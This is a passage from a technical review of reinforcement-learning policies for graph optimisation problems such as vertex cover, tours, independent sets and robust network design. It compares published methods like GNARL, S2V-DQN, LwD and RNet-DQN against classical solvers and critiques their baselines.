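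Larger moves shorten the sequence that a policy has to get right. Fagan and colleagues replaced the basic moves with substitutions, which insert one word into the other at a place where at least one letter cancels. Each position then has more possible moves, but a solution needs fewer of them. If 20 basic moves amount to four substitutions with 400 options each, the number of possible sequences drops from 4 × 10²¹ to about 3 × 10¹⁰. With substitutions and a standard form for rotated words, greedy search matched the old version's results by examining 614 positions per problem instead of a million.

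Both changes depend on existing mathematics. An earlier proof guarantees that substitutions are sufficient if the conjecture is true. Without such a proof, choosing a larger move might remove the only route to a solution. Assuming a symmetry that doesn't hold would force the network to treat different problems alike.

A search can also return to any position on its list, whereas a policy that makes a bad choice usually wastes the rest of the run and then starts again from the beginning. But a search needs an exact simulator and a rule for choosing which position to continue from. Here, people chose that rule, which is based on word length.

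Greedy search still solves more positions on this benchmark than PPO. The new greedy search solved 640, up from 533 for the old one, which accounts for all of the more than 100 newly solved cases. The best PPO policy solved 610, up from 457 in earlier work. The 640 solvable positions were also in its training set, and it solved none outside them. Fagan and colleagues conclude that further progress will need learning methods rather than small improvements to classical search, but their counts don't support this yet. Solution length is better evidence for learning. On hard positions that both methods solved, PPO's solutions were usually much shorter, and greedy search found the shorter one only twice.

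### Demonstrations

An expert can help a policy find the reward by playing the first steps of a task. In the seven-step task with ten choices per step, random guessing would take about ten million tries to find the reward. If an expert plays the first six steps, the policy needs about ten tries to find the last one. Once the policy has learned that step, the expert plays only the first five, and the policy needs about ten more tries to learn the sixth. Repeating this until the policy plays every step itself takes roughly 70 tries in total.

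Starting by copying an expert requires one that reaches the reward at least sometimes. AlphaTensor has no such expert, so it builds random problems backwards from their solutions and learns from those. With a graded reward, even a mediocre expert may seem worth copying at the start, since the policy can improve on it later.

Schutz and colleagues tested that idea on round trips. Their weak expert always goes to the nearest city that it hasn't visited. They trained one policy by PPO alone for a million picks and cloned another from 100,000 runs of the weak expert. A third was a clone that then trained by PPO for a million picks. The fourth did the same, but they chose which saved version to keep using graphs of up to 80 cities as well as the usual 20. The table shows how much longer than the best possible the tours were:

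| Training | 40 cities | 100 cities | 200 cities | 1,000 cities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO alone | 5.0% | 11.8% | 19.2% | 31.8% |
| Clone alone | 16.3% | 20.3% | 22.7% | 26.7% |
| Clone, then PPO | 5.3% | 14.0% | 24.7% | 63.7% |
| Clone, then PPO, larger validation graphs | 4.8% | 12.1% | 20.2% | 41.1% |

The warm start didn't help. At 40 cities, the differences between the three policies that used PPO were about as large as the spread between training runs. At 1,000 cities, the warm-started policy was far worse than PPO alone or the clone alone, though its results varied widely.

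### How a poor teacher narrows the search

Copying a weak expert can keep a learner from finding the best solution. Suppose the expert always travels to the nearest unvisited city, and four cities lie on a straight road at 0, 1, 4 and −1.5 km. Starting at 0, the expert goes to 1, then to −1.5 (2.5 km away, versus 3 km for the city at 4), then to 4 and home, for a total of 13 km. Going from 1 to 4 and then to −1.5 before returning home takes 11 km, the shortest possible.

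The mistake is in the second pick. From there, going to 4 leaves 10 km to travel, while going to −1.5 leaves 12 km. An untrained policy picks each half of the time, but a clone of the nearest-city rule might go to 4 only 1% of the time. As in the vertex cover example, the policy gradient multiplies a pick's advantage by its probability, so its push towards the better pick is about 25 times weaker for the clone than for the untrained policy. When an improvement takes several unlikely picks in a row, their probabilities multiply, as they do with a single rewarded sequence.

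This may not be what went wrong with GNARL's tours. On small graphs, the warm-started policy moved beyond its teacher, and its excess over the best tour length fell from 16.3% to 5.3%. But it lost the nearest-city rule's steadiness on large graphs. Every training graph had at most 20 cities, so PPO's training didn't reward preserving behaviour that matters only at 1,000. Using larger graphs to choose among saved versions reduced the excess from 63.7% to 41.1%, which suggests some versions generalised better than others and scores on 20-city graphs couldn't distinguish them.

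The teacher also didn't help on the knapsack problem, where the task is to pack the most valuable set of items under a weight limit. The teacher in Li and colleagues' study was a depth-first search through all the combinations, which is correct but slow. The reward was each improvement in the best value found so far, so it gave feedback throughout the run. Training on reward alone produced better packings than training on reward with the teacher, and matched the depth-first search in a fifth of the steps.

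### When to trust an expert

Berthelot, Preux and Akrour (2026), in *When (and How) to Trust the Expert*, compared five ways of using an expert on four control tasks, such as flying a simulated aircraft along a circle, and found that no method was best in every test. They used 50 or 100 seeds per method, many more than is usual, and deliberately made the experts worse in some tests.

The closest match to GNARL's warm start runs the expert for the first part of training, then lets the policy continue alone. With a well-tuned expert, this method had the best score on the aircraft task, 9,651. With a badly tuned expert, it scored −6,590, slightly worse than training without any expert (−6,099), because the policy had to learn from a store of bad experience and had no way to request better examples. Methods that handed over gradually within each run, or chose between the expert and the policy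 at every step, were less harmed by a badly tuned expert.

Continuing to consult the expert can keep the policy's actions from being tried. One method always takes whichever action the critic rates higher, the expert's or the policy's. Wherever the critic rates the expert's action higher, the policy's action goes untried, so the critic never corrects its estimate of that action. On a task where the expert was already almost as good as plain reinforcement learning, this method scored slightly below training without an expert. Berthelot and colleagues' method, EDGE, chooses between the two actions at random, with probabilities that depend on the ratings, so the policy's actions always get some trials.

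Berthelot and colleagues turn their results into a rule that compares the expert with a short trial of reinforcement learning without it. If the expert scores above about 90% of what the trial reaches, it makes sense to keep the expert and learn small corrections to its actions. Below about 60%, small corrections can't fix it, and the policy needs more freedom. They derived the rule from the same four tasks they tested it on, all with continuous actions, so whether it applies to picking nodes in a graph is unknown.

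Tours would be an awkward case for trial and error because the ranking of policies depends on the number of cities. In a trial on 40 cities, the nearest-city rule would look clearly worse than PPO, with tours 16.3% above the best length compared with 5.0%. A trial on 1,000 cities would reverse the order, because the clone had the shortest tours of the four policies at that size.

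## Graph problems that already have good solvers

Researchers have mostly tested reward-trained policies on problems such as finding short tours and small vertex covers. People have been writing programs for these problems for decades, so a new policy has to compete with strong existing solvers. Complexity theory also limits how good any fast algorithm can be.

### What complexity theory allows

A policy like GNARL's builds a vertex cover with at most one pick per node, and each pick takes one pass of the network over the graph. The running time therefore grows as a fixed power of the graph's size, which computer scientists usually consider fast. Finding the smallest cover is NP-hard, so if such a policy found it on every graph, whatever its reward or training, P would equal NP.

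There is also a limit to how close to the smallest cover a fast algorithm can guarantee to get. A simple algorithm picks any edge that the cover doesn't yet touch, adds both of its ends, and repeats. No two of the picked edges share a node, and every cover needs at least one end of each, so the result is at most twice the minimum size. In October 2026, OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture with a certificate for the proof checker Lean. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) explains that the conjecture makes many optimisation problems NP-hard to approximate even slightly better than semidefinite programming does, a method that solves a looser version of the problem and rounds the answer. For vertex cover, no fast algorithm can therefore guarantee any fixed factor below 2, such as 1.99, unless P equals NP. For maximum cut, which asks for a split of the nodes into two groups with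 as much edge weight as possible between them, the best possible guarantee is about 87.9% of the largest cut.

Later that month, OpenAI announced that its system had disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how slow exact algorithms for such problems must be, and published the argument with a formal version in Lean. As Popular AI (2026) points out in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?*, such a result would not make P equal NP, so the limits above still stand.

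A guarantee has to hold for the worst graph, though, and a policy can do much better than the guarantee on average over a family of graphs. Some families may be hard on average too. An independent set is a set of nodes with no edge between any two of them, and the nodes outside a vertex cover form one. In a large random graph with n nodes and an average of d edges per node, the largest independent set has about 2n ln d / d nodes. Going through the nodes in random order and adding each one that shares no edge with those already chosen gets about half that many. Theorists have conjectured that no fast algorithm can beat half by any fixed percentage.

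Wu, Zhao and Arora (2025), in *Unrealized Expectations*, compared this conjecture with what programs achieve. With 10,000 nodes and an average of 1,000 edges per node, half of the theoretical maximum is about 69 nodes. A rule that always takes the node with the fewest remaining neighbours found 87, and KaMIS, the best classical solver for the problem, found 94. These results don't refute the conjecture, which concerns graphs that grow without limit. A theorem in the paper that proposed the conjecture applies only to graphs with more than 10¹⁷ nodes. At practical sizes, both learned and hand-written algorithms have room to do better than the theory suggests.

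### Training data for hard problems

Yehuda, Gabel and Schuster (2020), in *It's Not What Machines Can Learn, It's What We Cannot Teach*, proved a limit on training with correct answers. If a graph has a cover with at most k nodes, the cover itself is a short proof that one exists. Most theorists believe that for some graphs without such a cover, there is no short proof that none exists, an assumption written as NP ≠ coNP.

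Now suppose that a fast program generates random graphs together with correct answers. The program's coin flips are a short proof of each answer, because anyone can rerun the program with the same flips and get the same graph and answer. So every "no" it generates has a short proof. If some graphs whose answer is "no" have no short proof, the program can never generate them with their answers, and the question is no longer NP-hard for the graphs it does generate. The only alternative is an exact solver, which can label any graph but may take exponential time.

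Yehuda and colleagues showed how this can mislead researchers. They trained a network to decide whether the results of one database query always include those of another, which is also an NP-complete problem. To make the training data, they labelled some pairs of queries with a theorem prover, then turned each pair into 100 examples using rewrites that preserve the answer. The network got 94.2% of new examples right when the same procedure had made them. It did worse on a complete list of 537 million short pairs, even though always answering "no" would have scored over 90% there, and worse still on long pairs.

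Schutz and colleagues write that this analysis doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, which they count as another reason to use it on NP-hard problems. They are right that it doesn't apply, and Yehuda and colleagues also exempt methods that don't need labels. Adding up the weights in a cover doesn't require a solver, so a training program can use any graph it can generate.

But the exemption is narrow, because the trained policy is still a fast algorithm and so can't be exact on every graph. It also gets only half of the information that labels would provide, since finding a cover with k nodes proves that one exists, but failing to find one doesn't prove that none exists.

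Reinforcement learning doesn't need labels, which helps most when the training graphs are too large to label. GNARL doesn't use this advantage, since exact solvers can handle all the small graphs in its training sets for vertex cover and tours. Dai and colleagues trained S2V-DQN on larger vertex cover graphs, with up to 500 nodes.

### S2V-DQN in 2017

For their main test of size generalisation, Dai and colleagues trained S2V-DQN on graphs with 50 to 100 nodes and tested it on graphs with up to 1,200. The table compares its average result with the best solution that a conventional solver found within an hour. A ratio of 1 would mean that S2V-DQN matched the solver, and higher ratios are worse.

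| Problem | 50–100 nodes | 500–600 nodes | 1,000–1,200 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vertex cover | 1.003 | 1.005 | 1.006 |
| Maximum cut | 1.015 | 1.018 | 1.004 |
| Round trip | 1.073 | 1.098 | 1.107 |

On maximum cut, it averaged about 98% or more of the solver's value at every size, far above the 87.9% that a fast algorithm can guarantee. The apparent improvement on the largest graphs is probably due to weaker solutions from the solver, which had one hour regardless of graph size. Dai and colleagues note that the solver's solutions typically get worse as graphs grow.

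S2V-DQN's results on vertex cover look excellent, partly because it was compared with weak methods. Two were classical algorithms, one that adds both ends of an edge and one that does the same with a better choice of edges. The third was an earlier neural method that doesn't make full use of the graph's structure. On a real network, S2V-DQN scored 1.002 and the best of the other methods scored 1.22. Dai and colleagues didn't include the obvious rule of adding one node at a time, starting with the node that covers the most edges.

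Wu and colleagues later tested the fewest-neighbours rule on 1,000-node graphs of the same general type, in which new nodes tend to attach to well-connected ones. It left a cover of 587 nodes on average, compared with 583 for KaMIS, a ratio of 1.008. That is close to S2V-DQN's 1.006 on graphs of 1,000 to 1,200 nodes. The comparison is rough, because the graphs and reference solvers were different and the rule had 20 tries at each graph. But it suggests that most of S2V-DQN's lead came from the choice of methods it was compared with.

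S2V-DQN was also fast. It needed 11 seconds on one GPU to cover a graph with 1,200 nodes. The conventional solver took about as long or longer to reach its second solution, which was still worse than S2V-DQN's.

Dai and colleagues found that on vertex cover, the policy balanced a node's number of edges against keeping the rest of the graph connected. To see why this can help, suppose a hub H is joined to A, B and C, each of which has one further neighbour of its own. A rule based only on the number of edges starts with H, which has three edges while the others have two or fewer. That leaves three separate edges, each needing another node, for a total of four. The best cover, {A, B, C}, has three. Picking A first keeps the uncovered part of the graph connected, so a preference for connectedness counts against starting with H.

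On maximum cut, the policy picked nodes to avoid cancelling edges already in the cut. Dai and colleagues call these strategies new and interesting algorithms. Their evidence is a set of figures that trace the policy's picks on example graphs. They don't give a rule for weighing connectedness against the number of edges, so nobody could program the strategy from their description. By the standards in the first section, this is a learned heuristic with a plausible explanation.

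### From 16 nodes to 1,024

On weighted vertex cover, Schutz and colleagues compared their reward-trained and imitation-trained policies with PDNAR, a network He and Vitercik designed in 2025 for this kind of problem. PDNAR learns from the steps of an approximation algorithm as well as from the best solutions. Each number in the table is the weight of a method's cover divided by the weight of the cover found by a 1994 approximation algorithm, so lower is better.

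| Method | 16 nodes | 128 nodes | 1,024 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GNARL, reward | 0.939 | 0.943 | 0.945 |
| GNARL, imitation | 0.940 | 0.946 | 0.950 |
| PDNAR | 0.943 | 0.958 | 0.957 |
| PDNAR without the algorithm's steps | 1.142 | 1.099 | 1.095 |

The reward-trained policies did best at every size, although all their training graphs had 16 nodes. Their lead over imitation at 1,024 nodes is only half a percentage point, but it is larger than the spread between training runs. Reward may suit this problem better because imitation treats every departure from the expert's cover as an error, while reward depends on how much the departure worsens the cover. If that is right, the advantage should be smaller on graphs where every mistake worsens the cover by about the same amount.

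The 1994 algorithm is a weak baseline, though. With the setting that Schutz and colleagues used, it guarantees only that its cover weighs at most 2.22 times the minimum. If its covers are typically 10% heavier than the minimum, a ratio of 0.945 puts GNARL's about 4% above the minimum. If they are 30% heavier, GNARL's are about 23% above it. Likewise, the steady ratio from 16 to 1,024 nodes shows only that the weights of both methods' covers change at about the same rate as graphs grow. An exact solver could have found the minimum for at least the smaller test graphs.

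Schutz and colleagues did rule out early stopping as the main explanation for GNARL's lead. GNARL stops as soon as its nodes form a cover, whereas the approximation algorithm may include nodes that it doesn't need. They fed the algorithm's covers into GNARL's environment one node at a time, in random order. Early stopping made the covers at most 0.6% lighter, which accounts for little of GNARL's 5% to 6% lead.

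GNARL was also tested with its message-passing network replaced by Rodionov and Prokhorenkova's discrete one, which executes several textbook algorithms without error. This version did much worse than the approximation algorithm on vertex cover, whether it learned by imitation or reward. Restricting a network to a few fixed states helps it follow an exact procedure, but apparently doesn't help it estimate which node to pick.

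### Tours of up to 1,000 cities

Tours are a stronger test because the exact solver Concorde found the shortest tour for every test graph. The table gives the average excess over that length. Christofides, a heuristic from 1976, connects the cities with the shortest possible tree, adds links so that a single walk can cover the whole network without repeating a link, and then follows that walk, skipping cities already visited. It guarantees a tour at most 1.5 times as long as the shortest, provided that no detour is shorter than the direct route.

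| Cities | Reward | Reward, a tenth of the training | Reward with insertion | Imitation | Christofides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 3.0% | 5.0% | 5.3% | 2.2% | 10.1% |
| 100 | 8.6% | 11.8% | 11.3% | 4.4% | 12.1% |
| 200 | 16.7% | 19.2% | 15.4% | 6.4% | 12.2% |
| 1,000 | 45.2% | 31.8% | 20.7% | 11.8% | 12.2% |

Training on reward alone beat the Christofides heuristic at up to 100 cities but lost to it at 200 or more. Imitating Concorde's tours did better than training on reward at every size. At 1,000 cities, imitation's lead over Christofides was too small to be meaningful, because the imitation results varied by 1.4 points between training runs.

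The policies with a tenth of the training were worse at 40 cities and better at 1,000, possibly because the extra training made the policy specialise in small tours. But the 1,000-city results for the long runs varied by about 15 points between seeds, more than the 13-point gap between the two averages. With five seeds, this is only a hint that longer training hurts performance at 1,000 cities. Starting from a weak expert didn't solve the problem either, as the previous section described.

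Changing the environment made a larger difference. Normally, GNARL adds each chosen city to the end of the tour. In the "insertion" version, the transition function inserts the city wherever it lengthens the tour least. This cut the excess by more than half at 1,000 cities but raised it at 40. The improvement is largely due to the insertion rule, an old hand-written heuristic that works the same way at any size, so the policy has less to learn and less can go wrong on large graphs.

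S2V-DQN also used insertion and trained on larger graphs of 50 to 100 cities, and its excess grew only from 7% to 11% as tours reached 1,200 cities. This shows that a reward-trained policy doesn't have to collapse at 1,000 cities. It doesn't prove that S2V-DQN was the better method, because its test cities came in clusters and some of its reference tours may not have been the shortest. In May 2026, Terranova and colleagues still listed generalisation across graphs and scaling to large ones as weaknesses of such methods.

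GNARL is also slow. On one processor core, it took 12.5 seconds to plan a tour of 100 cities and 15,000 seconds (over four hours) to plan one of 1,000. Ten times as many cities means ten times as many picks, and each pick processes about 100 times as many links. An earlier neural method that predicts links and then searches for a tour was nearly as slow, at 12,800 seconds.

Schutz and colleagues say they don't intend GNARL to compete with specialised methods for tours. They included the problem to compare GNARL with that earlier method, and GNARL beat it at every size when trained by imitation. This is a fair defence of the paper, but it also means that someone who wants a short tour has no reason to use GNARL.

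### An independent test on independent sets

Comparisons by a method's developers tend to favour it, if only because they tune it more carefully. Wu and colleagues, who had no method of their own to promote, tested nine methods for finding large independent sets on the same graphs. Two of the nine use reinforcement learning or a closely related approach. LwD, from 2020, uses reinforcement learning and adds several nodes to the set per step. LTFT, from 2023, adds one node at a time and is a GFlowNet, a model that learns to produce solutions with probabilities proportional to their reward.

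The conditions favoured the learned methods. Each trained on 4,000 graphs of the same kind and size as the test graphs, for up to 96 hours on an A100, a powerful data-centre GPU. At test time, each produced 20 solutions per graph and kept the best. The classical programs ran on a single processor thread for up to 24 hours. The table shows how much smaller each method's average set was than that of ReduMIS, the stronger version of KaMIS, on random graphs.

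| Nodes | Average edges per node | Fewest-neighbours rule | LwD | LTFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 4.1% | 1.5% | 6.1% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 9.0% | 4.1% | 8.6% |
| 3,000 | 10 | 4.9% | 2.1% | 6.9% |
| 3,000 | 100 | 8.9% | 5.3% | 8.7% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 8.5% | none | none |

LwD was the best of the learned methods despite being the oldest. It never beat ReduMIS by any meaningful margin, and it fell further behind as graphs became larger or denser. Neither LwD nor LTFT could train on 10,000-node graphs within the limits, while ReduMIS can handle a million nodes. LwD's result for 3,000 nodes and 100 edges comes from a training run that ended before reaching its target, so the method may be able to do better.

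LTFT did about as well as the fewest-neighbours rule, and Wu and colleagues traced its choices to find out why. On most of the random graphs with an average of at least 30 edges per node, it chose a node with the fewest remaining neighbours in over 85% of steps. Training on reward had largely recovered a rule that can be written in one line. LTFT did worse where it departed from the rule more often.

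The best programs don't follow the fewest-neighbours rule throughout. Wu and colleagues put each finished set into the order in which the rule would most naturally have built it, then counted how often each node was the rule's choice. ReduMIS, and to some extent LwD, departed from the rule in the first third of the order and mostly agreed with it afterwards. The rule is short-sighted at the start, when a bad choice can exclude many good ones, but it is good enough near the end. LwD's score is less interesting than the fact that it seems to have learned some of this from reward alone.

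Whether LwD beat the simple rule depended on the type of graph. On a harder family with 800 to 1,200 nodes, LwD's sets were 24% smaller than those of ReduMIS, while the rule's were only 9% smaller. LwD did better than the rule on some dense graphs in which new nodes attach to well-connected ones. With 1,000 nodes and 150 edges for each new node, the rule found sets of about 82 nodes, while LwD and ReduMIS both found the best set, which has 150. A learned method can therefore exploit structure that a simple rule misses, but in this case a classical solver exploited it too.

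On two collections of real graphs, nearly every method got almost the same result. On one collection, the simple rule averaged 350.73 nodes and ReduMIS 350.66. These graphs are either small or sparse, so a paper that tested only on them could truthfully report matching the best solver without showing that its learned method is any good.

### The argument about baselines

Wu and colleagues say that most papers on learned methods for independent sets leave the fewest-neighbours rule out of their comparisons. A method that beats other neural networks may still lose to this rule, which needs no training. The vertex cover tests for S2V-DQN and GNARL have a similar gap. The only classical method in GNARL's main comparison is the 1994 approximation algorithm.

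Papers on tours and delivery routes usually compare their results with those of stronger solvers. *Self-Supervised Combinatorial Optimization with Constraints via Frank-Wolfe* (2026) compares its tours with those from Concorde and from LKH3, a leading heuristic that repeatedly improves a tour by exchanging links. *Reward-Weighted Preference Optimization for Selective Combinatorial Optimization Problems* (2026) also compares against LKH3 on tours and truck routes, and against specialised solvers on two other problems.

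The details of such comparisons can still bias them. The first of these papers runs LKH3 for 500 trials, and the second takes its LKH3 settings from a 2019 paper on neural routing. Such a heuristic keeps improving its answer as it runs, so a single setting shows its performance at only one running time. A fair test would compare all the methods at several shared time limits. The second paper also retrained two of its neural rivals under its own conditions but used published weights for the rest, so its rivals were not all trained the same way.

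For tours, Wu and colleagues cite studies from 2022 and 2024 in which neural methods often struggled to beat specialised solvers under careful testing. They conclude that the claimed advantages weaken on both problems as tests become more thorough.

One defence of learned solvers is speed. Dai and colleagues originally argued that a company that routes trucks in the same city every day can justify a long training run if each new plan then takes seconds. Wu and colleagues don't refute this, because they report time limits rather than running times, and a 24-hour limit gives a classical solver far longer than a dispatcher would. However, the fewest-neighbours rule is also fast, and LTFT didn't reliably beat it.

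Another reply is that learned methods do better on graphs outside the benchmark. LwD's developers reported that it beat KaMIS on very large, very sparse random graphs, which Wu and colleagues did not test. A separate 2022 benchmark found the two about equal on such graphs. Matching KaMIS would be a respectable result for a learned method, but KaMIS is free and needs no GPU.

A compromise is to combine the two approaches. Wu and colleagues tried adding a standard local search, which swaps nodes in and out of a finished set, to each method's output. It helped most methods but hardly changed LwD's result. On graphs with 1,000 nodes and an average of 30 edges per node, LwD's sets grew from 158.4 to 158.6 nodes, compared with 163.8 for ReduMIS. Wu and colleagues suggest using a network for the early choices, where the simple rule is weakest, and the rule for the rest. Their analysis of the choices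 supports this idea, but they didn't build such a system.

The strongest argument for learned solvers is that one method can serve many problems, while a program like KaMIS took years of work on a single one. That generality is of little use to someone whose problem is already well studied. Schutz and colleagues concede that, with few exceptions, solvers found by reinforcement learning still perform worse than traditional ones, and argue that the case for them is stronger where no powerful solver exists.

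## Graph problems without a good solver

Mathematicians have worked on the travelling salesperson problem for about 70 years, and solvers now handle tens of millions of cities. Far fewer people have studied where to add ten power lines so that a grid survives more failures. That problem has no strong program for a neural network to copy and no exact solver to label training examples. But a computer can simulate failures in any proposed grid and score the result, and reinforcement learning can train on that score alone.

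Reinforcement learning also faces weaker competition on these problems. People mostly attack them with generic searches such as hill climbing, which makes small changes to a solution and keeps those that raise the score. In their 2024 survey, Darvariu and colleagues argue that these searches are short-sighted. They judge each change separately, so they reject a change that helps only after several more, while a policy trained on total reward can learn to make it. A trained policy also applies what it has learned to the next graph, whereas a generic search starts from scratch.

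### Adding edges to a fragile network

Robust graph construction, the edge-adding problem from the section on rewards, is a good test of this argument. The score is the average fraction of nodes that have to fail before the rest falls into separate pieces, and it depends on the order in which the nodes fail. Removing nodes at random models accidents, and removing the nodes with the most edges first models an attack on the hubs.

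Take the five-node graph from the first section, with edges A–B, A–C, B–D, C–D and D–E. An attack removes D first, because D has three edges, and this cuts off E. The network breaks after one removal out of five and scores 0.2. One extra edge changes the score as follows:

| New edge | Score under attack |
|---|---|
| A–D | 0.2 |
| B–C | 0.33 |
| A–E, B–E or C–E | 0.4 |

The best choices all give E a second link, and a program can find them by trying each edge in turn. The same approach fails on a hub joined to four outer nodes. Removing the hub leaves four separate nodes, so the score is 0.2. Adding one or two edges between outer nodes doesn't change the score. It rises to 0.4 only when a third edge joins the outer nodes into a chain. A greedy search always adds the edge with the largest immediate gain, but every candidate gets the same score at the first two steps, so the search has to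 choose arbitrarily.

### RNet-DQN

Darvariu, Hailes and Musolesi (2021), in *Goal-directed graph construction using reinforcement learning*, trained RNet-DQN on this problem using Q-learning and the same type of graph neural network as S2V-DQN. RNet-DQN picks the two endpoints of each new edge one at a time. It gets a reward only after adding the last edge, because scoring a network is slow. Each score for a 20-node network averages 40 simulated removal orders, and each simulation checks after every removal whether the network is still connected.

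They trained on 10,000 graphs of 20 nodes, separately for each combination of graph type, removal order and number of new edges (two, five or ten). Random graphs had a fifth of all possible edges. In preferential-attachment graphs, each new node joins two existing ones and favours those that already have many edges, which produces hubs. They repeated each setting with 50 seeds, and a run with ten new edges took about 3.5 hours.

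The baselines were greedy search and several hand-written rules. One rule joins the two nodes whose edge counts have the lowest product. Another treats the network as an electrical circuit and joins the two nodes with the most resistance between them. The table shows the gain in score from adding ten edges.

| Network and removal order | Lowest edge counts | Highest resistance | Greedy | RNet-DQN, average | RNet-DQN, best of 50 |
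|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferential, random | 0.158 | 0.180 | 0.141 | 0.211 | 0.222 |
| Preferential, attack | 0.246 | 0.232 | 0.116 | 0.272 | 0.289 |
| Random graph, random | 0.238 | 0.253 | 0.217 | 0.240 | 0.249 |
| Random graph, attack | 0.306 | 0.299 | 0.477 | 0.461 | 0.482 |

The best run had the highest score, or tied for it, in eight of the 12 settings. The average run beat every rule and greedy search in only four, all on preferential-attachment graphs with five or ten new edges. This advantage appeared only with more edges, which fits the argument about looking ahead. Greedy search did best on random graphs under attack, where there is more often one weakest node that a single edge can help.

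Policies trained on 20-node networks kept working on networks of up to 100 nodes when the failures were random. Under attack, they did worse than the simpler methods as the networks grew.

Darvariu and colleagues also trained RNet-DQN separately on each of 14 national road and power networks, with 20 to 50 nodes. Under attack, the average run beat every other method on 12 of the 14, but under random failures it did so on only four. On Ireland's power grid under attack, it gained 0.259, compared with 0.106 for the best rival. Their claim that RNet-DQN performed best on all the real networks nearly holds for the best of ten runs, but not for the average run. On Finland's roads under attack, even the best run gained 0.300, compared with 0.307 for greedy search.

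Reporting the best of ten runs is reasonable when there is one network to improve, because a planner can score all ten results and keep the best. But training on one network is then a search on that network. The experiments on real networks took about 1,240 hours, or over four hours per run, while the competing methods made a single pass. A fairer comparison would have included a search that keeps improving its answer for the same four hours.

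To protect a network against random failures, RNet-DQN typically gave more links to a few central nodes, and to protect it against attacks, it spread the new links around the network. Both patterns could be starting points for a hand-written rule, although the researchers found no interpretable pattern in some solutions.

### GNARL on the same problem

Schutz and colleagues trained GNARL on the same 20-node networks and tested it on networks of up to 100 nodes. With no strong expert available, they used greedy search as a weak one. They compared PPO alone, a clone of greedy search, and a clone further trained with PPO. The table shows the gain in score at 50 nodes, the largest size for which they report greedy search results.

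| Network and removal order | PPO | Clone | Clone, then PPO | RNet-DQN | Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferential, random | 0.373 | 0.426 | 0.398 | 0.396 | 0.271 |
| Preferential, attack | 0.534 | 0.021 | 0.491 | 0.283 | 0.060 |
| Random graph, random | 0.124 | 0.135 | 0.126 | 0.119 | 0.106 |
| Random graph, attack | 0.287 | 0.139 | 0.165 | 0.240 | 0.476 |

PPO's best result came on preferential-attachment graphs under attack. At 100 nodes it gained 0.558, twice as much as RNet-DQN (0.278), while the clone gained almost nothing (0.016). Greedy search did poorly on these graphs even at 20 nodes, so the clone had little to learn from it. The graphs have several hubs and many nodes with only two links, much like the hub with four outer nodes, so adding a single edge rarely helps.

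Some of PPO's lead over RNet-DQN may come from more training and tuning. GNARL trained for ten million picks, while RNet-DQN's settings give about 200,000 training steps for ten new edges. Schutz and colleagues also searched for good training settings, which the RNet-DQN team lacked the resources to do. They left the hand-written rules out of their comparison, and RNet-DQN had already done worse than simpler methods on large networks under attack, so doubling its score doesn't show that PPO beats the rule of joining the nodes with the fewest edges. At 20 nodes PPO looks better, with a gain of 0.331 against 0.246 for that rule in the earlier study.

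The number of edges to add also grows with the network. The budget is always 5% of all possible edges, which is ten new edges at 20 nodes and 248 at 100. A preferential-attachment graph of 100 nodes starts with only about 200 edges, so the policy more than doubles them, which is closer to designing a new network than to reinforcing the existing one.

On random graphs under attack, PPO beat greedy search at 20 nodes, 0.600 to 0.463. Greedy search overtook it between 30 and 40 nodes. Greedy search scores every candidate on the current network, so it doesn't depend on training at another size. The warm start made PPO generalize worse to larger graphs, as it did for tours. At 50 nodes, the warm-started policy gained 0.165 and PPO alone gained 0.287.

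Under random failures the clone did best, beating even the greedy search it had copied, by 0.426 to 0.271 on preferential-attachment graphs with 50 nodes. A likely reason is noise in the scores. If the breaking point varies by about 0.2 from one simulated failure order to the next, an average over 40 orders has an error of about 0.03, while a typical new edge adds only about 0.02. With about 150 candidate edges at 20 nodes, greedy search will often pick one that scored well by chance. The clone learns from greedy search's choices on 10,000 networks, so these chance picks largely cancel out and the clone learns the tendency to choose good edges.

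If that is right, greedy search was a weak baseline for a reason that is easy to fix. A program could test every candidate edge on the same simulated failures, so that luck would affect them all about equally.

These mixed results suggest that training on reward alone can find strategies that greedy search misses, even on networks five times larger than those in training. But the 20-node scores were not enough to predict which method would win at 50 nodes. At 20 nodes, PPO matched or beat greedy search and the clone in every setting but one, where it trailed the clone by 0.003. Someone with a real network can run every method and compare the scores instead of predicting the winner, because the objective is the one part of this problem that a computer can reliably calculate.

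### Rewiring without adding links

Adding links costs money, and a power station or router may have no room for more. Rewiring keeps the number of links at every node the same by removing two edges, A–C and B–D, and adding A–B and C–D.

In *Edge Rewiring Goes Neural*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2021) used PPO to train a system called ResiNet to choose these swaps. A network with 200 edges has up to 79,600 possible swaps, so the policy picks one edge and then the other, and it can also decide to stop. The reward for each swap is the change in a weighted sum of two scores, one for resilience and one for how well the network does its ordinary job.

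The main difficulty was that ordinary message passing in a graph neural network can't distinguish some very different networks when nodes have no features such as coordinates or weights, only links. For example, every node has two neighbours both in a ring of six nodes and in two separate triangles, so every node gets the same list of numbers in both cases, even though the triangles are already disconnected from each other. ResiNet therefore also processes copies of the network from which it has removed the best-connected nodes one after another. Removing one node turns the ring into a chain of five, and turns the triangles into one triangle and a separate pair, which message passing can distinguish. The copies also give the policy information about what would remain after an attack on the hubs.

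According to the 2024 survey by Darvariu and colleagues, ResiNet beat hill climbing, greedy search, an evolutionary algorithm and simulated annealing, a search that sometimes accepts a worse solution to avoid getting stuck. These are stronger baselines than the ones used to test RNet-DQN. Yang and colleagues describe ResiNet's gains as near-optimal, but they also note that finding the best rewiring is NP-hard, so on large networks nobody knows how far the results are from the optimum.

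A newer policy uses rewiring to produce varied networks with a chosen assortativity, the tendency of well-connected nodes to link to each other. *Reinforcement Learning for Graph Generation under a Hard Assortativity Constraint* (2026) reports that the policy takes less computing to train than ResiNet, which processes several copies of the network at every step. In the paper's comparison, a greedy method concentrated its changes on a few kinds of node pair.

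### Influence and shared goods

Influence maximisation means choosing a few people in a social network to receive a message first so that it spreads to as many others as possible. According to the survey, a 2021 system by Meirom and colleagues, trained with PPO, beat both an algorithm called Local Index Rank and rules based on a person's position in the network.

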